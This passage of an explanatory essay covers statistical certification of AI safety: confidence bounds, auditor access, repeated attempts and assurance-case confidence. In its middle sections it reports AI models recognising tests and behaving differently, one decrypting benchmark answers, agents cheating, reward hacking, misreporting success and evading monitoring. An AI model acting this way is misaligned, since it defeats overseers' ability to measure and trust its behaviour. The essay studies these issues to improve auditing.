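| Sampling | The labels are accurate | held-out tests, PAC-Bayes bounds on comparisons, conservative Bayesian bounds | new labels for a random sample |
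| Sampling | The test data match real use | the same bounds | a random sample of real use |
| Sampling, in part | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | every bound from tests of a finished policy | matched tests, real use and ideally the weights |
| Argument | People's choices reflect what they want in the assumed way | credible bounds, and any step from a reward model to policy loss | outside evidence on how people choose |
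| Argument | The prior gives the truth enough weight | credible and conservative Bayesian bounds | the record of similar systems |
| Argument | The features capture everything that matters | feature-matching bounds, credible bounds with fixed features | review by people who know the task |

### What records can show

An auditor can check the size of a compressed update by unpacking the file, applying the changes to the base model and confirming that the result is the model the developer wants to certify. The developer also has to fix the decoder, the program that unpacks the file, before seeing the data, like the rest of the prior. Otherwise, the decoder could already contain the trained network and produce it from a one-bit file.

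Developers can prove that they had a prior by a certain date if they publish its cryptographic hash by then. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. When the developer later reveals the file, the auditor hashes it and checks that the result matches the published string.

A dated hash doesn't prove that the developer hadn't yet seen the data, and it is weak evidence if the data were already public, as much of the material in Zhu, Alur and Kang's experiments was. The auditor can avoid this problem by collecting the data after the hash appears.

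A developer could also publish the hashes of many priors and reveal only the one that gives the best bound. Dividing δ among a million undisclosed priors would correct for this. For an 8,000-bit adapter and 300,000 comparisons, the correction would raise the penalty by only about 0.01 percentage points.

It is harder to show that nobody touched the held-out data. Unless the training logs are complete, data missing from them may still have been used. A model can also find test answers during the test itself. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers leak into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. An auditor therefore needs logs of both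 the model's training and what it looked up during the test. Writing new tests after the developer has frozen the model would remove most of the doubt about training.

### Several attempts on one test set

Suppose a developer tries 20 candidates on the same 300 pass-or-fail tests and submits one that passes them all. If it were the only candidate tried, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.99%. But if all 20 candidates fail 1% of the time, each has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests. If their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does.

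The union bound gives a simple correction, which is to replace δ with δ/k for k attempts. After 300 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate becomes

1 − (δ/k)^(1/300).

With δ = 5% and 20 attempts, the corrected limit is 1.98%, twice the uncorrected one. The developer would need 600 clean tests to bring the limit back down to 0.99%.

The correction still works if the developer revises the model after each failure, provided they learn only that it failed. Their next model can then depend on how many attempts have failed but not on any other test result, so k attempts can produce only k different models. With five attempts, the limit is 1.5%.

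More detailed feedback quickly weakens the guarantee. If the developer learns how many of the 300 tests each candidate failed, there are 301 possible reports per attempt, so the fifth model could be any of more than 8 billion. Allowing for all of them raises the limit to 8.2%. If the developer sees which tests failed, there are 2^300 possible reports, and the limit for the second attempt is 50%. These limits hold even if the developer exploits every detail of the reports. An honest developer would do much less damage, but an auditor who keeps the tests private and announces only "pass" or "fail" doesn't have to judge the developer's honesty.

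Developers may not know in advance how many attempts they will make. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes a loop in which developers train a model, compute a bound on its error, and collect more data if the bound is too high. It warns that adding data can break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Each pass also adds another chance of a false bound, even with fresh data. One remedy is to give attempt j a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)), since these probabilities never add up to more than δ. A fifth attempt then gets δ/30, and 300 tests without an error give an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate.

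### What sampling can show

Auditors can check labels by having experts relabel a random sample. Suppose the recorded labels show 40 harmful answers among 4,000, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 1.3%. The auditor rechecks 500 labels and finds 10 mistakes, so the share of wrong labels could be as high as 3.4%. In the worst case, every wrong label marks a harmful answer as harmless, and the upper limit on the true rate rises to about 4.7%. Confidence in this combined limit falls to 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labels, so rechecking more of them would help more than running more tests. This method works for harms that experts can recognise, but when the labels record preferences, two people can disagree without either being mistaken.

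An auditor needs a sample of real use to check that test data match it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well matched test data can predict a model's behaviour after release, using the best available data. They took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release.

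For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and found in 35.2, a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better where rates had changed by at least half.

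Differences between old and new conversations would have produced errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The larger errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Prompts from real use are therefore not enough if the model's tools are simulated. The same grader produced both sets of rates, so the comparison doesn't test whether the grader detects all misbehaviour.

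A statistical margin doesn't cover errors of this size. If an auditor certifies a failure rate below 0.99% from 300 simulated conversations, and the real rate can be 21 times the simulated one, the real rate could be as high as 21%.

### Models that recognise a test

Even well-matched prompts are not enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues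 found scores of up to 0.83 on an earlier set of transcripts.

We can convert these scores into a possible gap between failure rates in tests and in real use. If the rates at which a model flags tests and real use as tests differ by at most t at any threshold, its AUROC can't exceed 1 − (1 − t)²/2. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 can therefore, at some threshold, flag tests at a rate at least 53 percentage points higher than real use. If it behaved well whenever it flagged a test and badly otherwise, it would fail at least 53 points more often in use than in tests. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they change their behaviour as a result.

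More tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose a model recognises 270 of an auditor's 300 tests, never fails a test it recognises, and also passes the other 30. Only those 30 are informative about its behaviour in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.99%. If it recognises every test, the limit is 100% however many tests there are.

The evidence on whether models act on this ability is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that trained a model to behave differently in tests, and a 2026 study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. More recent measurements found effects in opposite directions:

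- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts AI agents to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative.
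- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the purpose of the test did. A correct statement and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

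In the first experiment, a certificate based on tests that included the benchmark line would have understated the cheating rate without that line by a factor of five. In the second study, test results would have been too pessimistic. Because the error can go in either direction, an auditor can't correct for test recognition with a standard margin.

Auditors can't rely on a model's own reasoning to reveal the problem either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

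Developers can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which this method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In cheema's view, the report gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An auditor would need that estimate to adjust a bound.

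An auditor can estimate how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signal of that suspicion and repeating the test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour. An auditor can also run tests that resemble real use. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models suspected a test about as often as in real conversations, and far less often than in traditional tests.

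### Assumptions that only argument can support

Sampling can refute the remaining assumptions but not confirm them. If clinicians rate two of the hospital robot's lifts differently although every feature has the same value in both, the features leave something out. If nurses lift fast 60% of the time on busy shifts and 20% on quiet ones, a model of choice that ignores hurry is wrong. An auditor should run checks like these because they take little effort and a failed check shows that an assumption is false. But passing them proves little, since the next pair of lifts might differ in a way nobody has thought to compare, and some wrong models of choice fit all behaviour as well as the right one does.

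An auditor can't check the prior weight on the truth directly without knowing which theory is true, and an auditor who knew that wouldn't need the bound. The best substitute is a record of earlier beliefs of the same kind. Suppose engineers were 90% sure of the failure rate of each of 20 similar systems, and were right about 18. Because the record covers only 20 systems, the exact 95% lower limit on how often such beliefs are right is 72%. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, weakening the belief from 90% to 72% raises the number of clean tests needed from 830 to about 2,200.

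### What auditors can see

An auditor who can only send prompts to a finished model can still get a bound from a held-out test by writing new tests and paying people to label the answers. The other checks require more access. The auditor needs the model's weights to count the bits of an update or suppress an internal signal, and the developer's logs to count the attempts.

Outsiders rarely get all of this. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, defines an audit as verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It describes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would withstand even deception, and recommends the first as a baseline for all frontier AI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), that level involves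 limited access and resembles the outside testing that AI companies already allow. A baseline audit might therefore support a bound based on the auditor's own tests, but probably not one that relies on the developer's training records.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". This is reasonable in that developers know their own systems best, but it lets the developer, who benefits from a good bound, control the number of attempts and the choice of prior.

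Public data can partly replace access to a company's usage records. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with public chat data and got weaker but still informative forecasts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own use. About 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. If the sessions were a random sample, the sampling error would be about a quarter of a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether people who share their sessions use the agents the same way other people do.

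### How a bound enters a safety case

After an auditor has checked what they can, someone still has to decide how far the bound supports a claim of safety. Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has three stages for this decision. Developers first build an argument in which every step is either logically valid or backed by weighty evidence. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Until they resolve a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that claim. Finally, they judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

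In the hospital robot's case, the claim might be that fewer than 1% of lifts injure a patient, and the evidence might be 300 lifts without an injury. A side-claim must connect the two by stating that the tested lifts resemble future ones and that clinicians notice injuries. A report of a 3% injury rate at another hospital would be a defeater for the claim itself. Evidence that clinicians miss bruises would undermine the test results. Evidence that nurses gave the robot only light patients during the tests would not cast doubt on the results, but it would undermine the assumption that the tested lifts resemble future ones.

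Assurance 2.0 can also attach probabilities to the argument. Suppose the bound has a failure probability of 5%, and the auditor is 80% confident in the side-claim. The bound can be false because the side-claim is false (20% probability) or because the side-claim is true but the sample was unlucky (at most 5%). So the auditor can be at least 75% confident that the bound is true.

Tightening δ therefore gains little. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean tests at δ = 5%, 459 at δ = 1% and 688 at δ = 0.1%, while the auditor's overall confidence rises from 75% to 79% and then to 79.9%. By this calculation, reducing δ alone can never raise it above 80%. Evidence that raised confidence in the side-claim to 95% would bring the total to 90% with the same 299 tests.

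(Strictly, the 75% applies before the auditor sees the results, because δ describes how often the procedure gives a false bound. If the test then gives a surprisingly good result, the auditor should become more suspicious of the side-claim, and working out by how much requires a prior.)

Real arguments have more parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The claim is that the developer could detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the system down within another one. Each step has evidence and a side-claim, and another side-claim is that the steps would follow one another without delay. The paper gives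 these seven parts illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90%.

They combined these numbers in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven confidences, which gives 17%. The sum of doubts subtracts each part's doubt from 100%. The doubts add up to 150%, so this method gives no confidence at all. To reach 95% by either method, every part would need a confidence of about 99.3%, and this is only a small part of the full safety case. (Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods. The product does need it, but the sum of doubts is the union bound and holds however the doubts are related.)

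The product falls so quickly because the claim needs all seven parts to be true. Confidence rises instead when either of two lines of evidence would be enough. If the auditor has 80% confidence in each and the doubts about them are independent, the combined confidence is 96%. A held-out test and a mechanical force limiter might come close to independence. Two held-out tests that use the same labellers aren't independent, because if the labellers miss bruises, both tests are wrong.

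### Whether numerical confidence informs or misleads

Safety engineers disagree about whether to attach such numbers at all. Barrett and colleagues argue that the numbers help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual diagrams of safety arguments leave experts to judge how to treat uncertainty and conflicting evidence. An explicit calculation at least lets others check that judgement.

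Critics of numerical methods also have evidence. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway found that some of the proposed methods can give implausible results, and that supporters usually illustrate the methods with examples instead of testing them. Of 19 practitioners interviewed, one had a positive view of numerical methods and 13 had a negative one. Many doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to a single trustworthy number. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute values from their method mean little, and recommend using them only for comparisons.

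Even comparisons can mislead, because a developer who lists more assumptions gets a lower figure. Suppose one developer lists a bound with δ = 5% and a single assumption held with 80% confidence, and gets 75%. A more careful developer with the same evidence lists two further assumptions, each held with 90% confidence, and gets 55%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these make the result more subjective. To make the inputs more consistent, they propose having language models estimate the probabilities as a panel of experts. The estimates would be easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

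A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An auditor with no evidence about an assumption would call it 50% probable, and so would one with 50 observations for it and 50 against. Herd and colleagues distinguish these cases by splitting each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which gives the first auditor an uncertainty of 100% and the second about 2%. More checking could change the first auditor's mind but is unlikely to change the second's.

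The numbers seem more useful for deciding what to check next than as a threshold for deployment. For the careful developer, the total doubt is 45 percentage points, of which sampling error accounts for 5 and the weakest assumption for 20. That ranking holds unless the estimates are badly wrong, but the remaining 55% depends on every estimate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that lower the statistical confidence in a claim to allow for doubts about its assumptions, but they call the calculation "very much a research topic".

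An auditor can also skip the final combination. Herd and colleagues allow a claim to remain conditional on its assumptions throughout the argument. The certificate for the robot would then state that, if the tested lifts resemble future ones and clinicians notice every injury, the injury rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Whoever decides on deployment would have to judge those two conditions openly, without an overall percentage.
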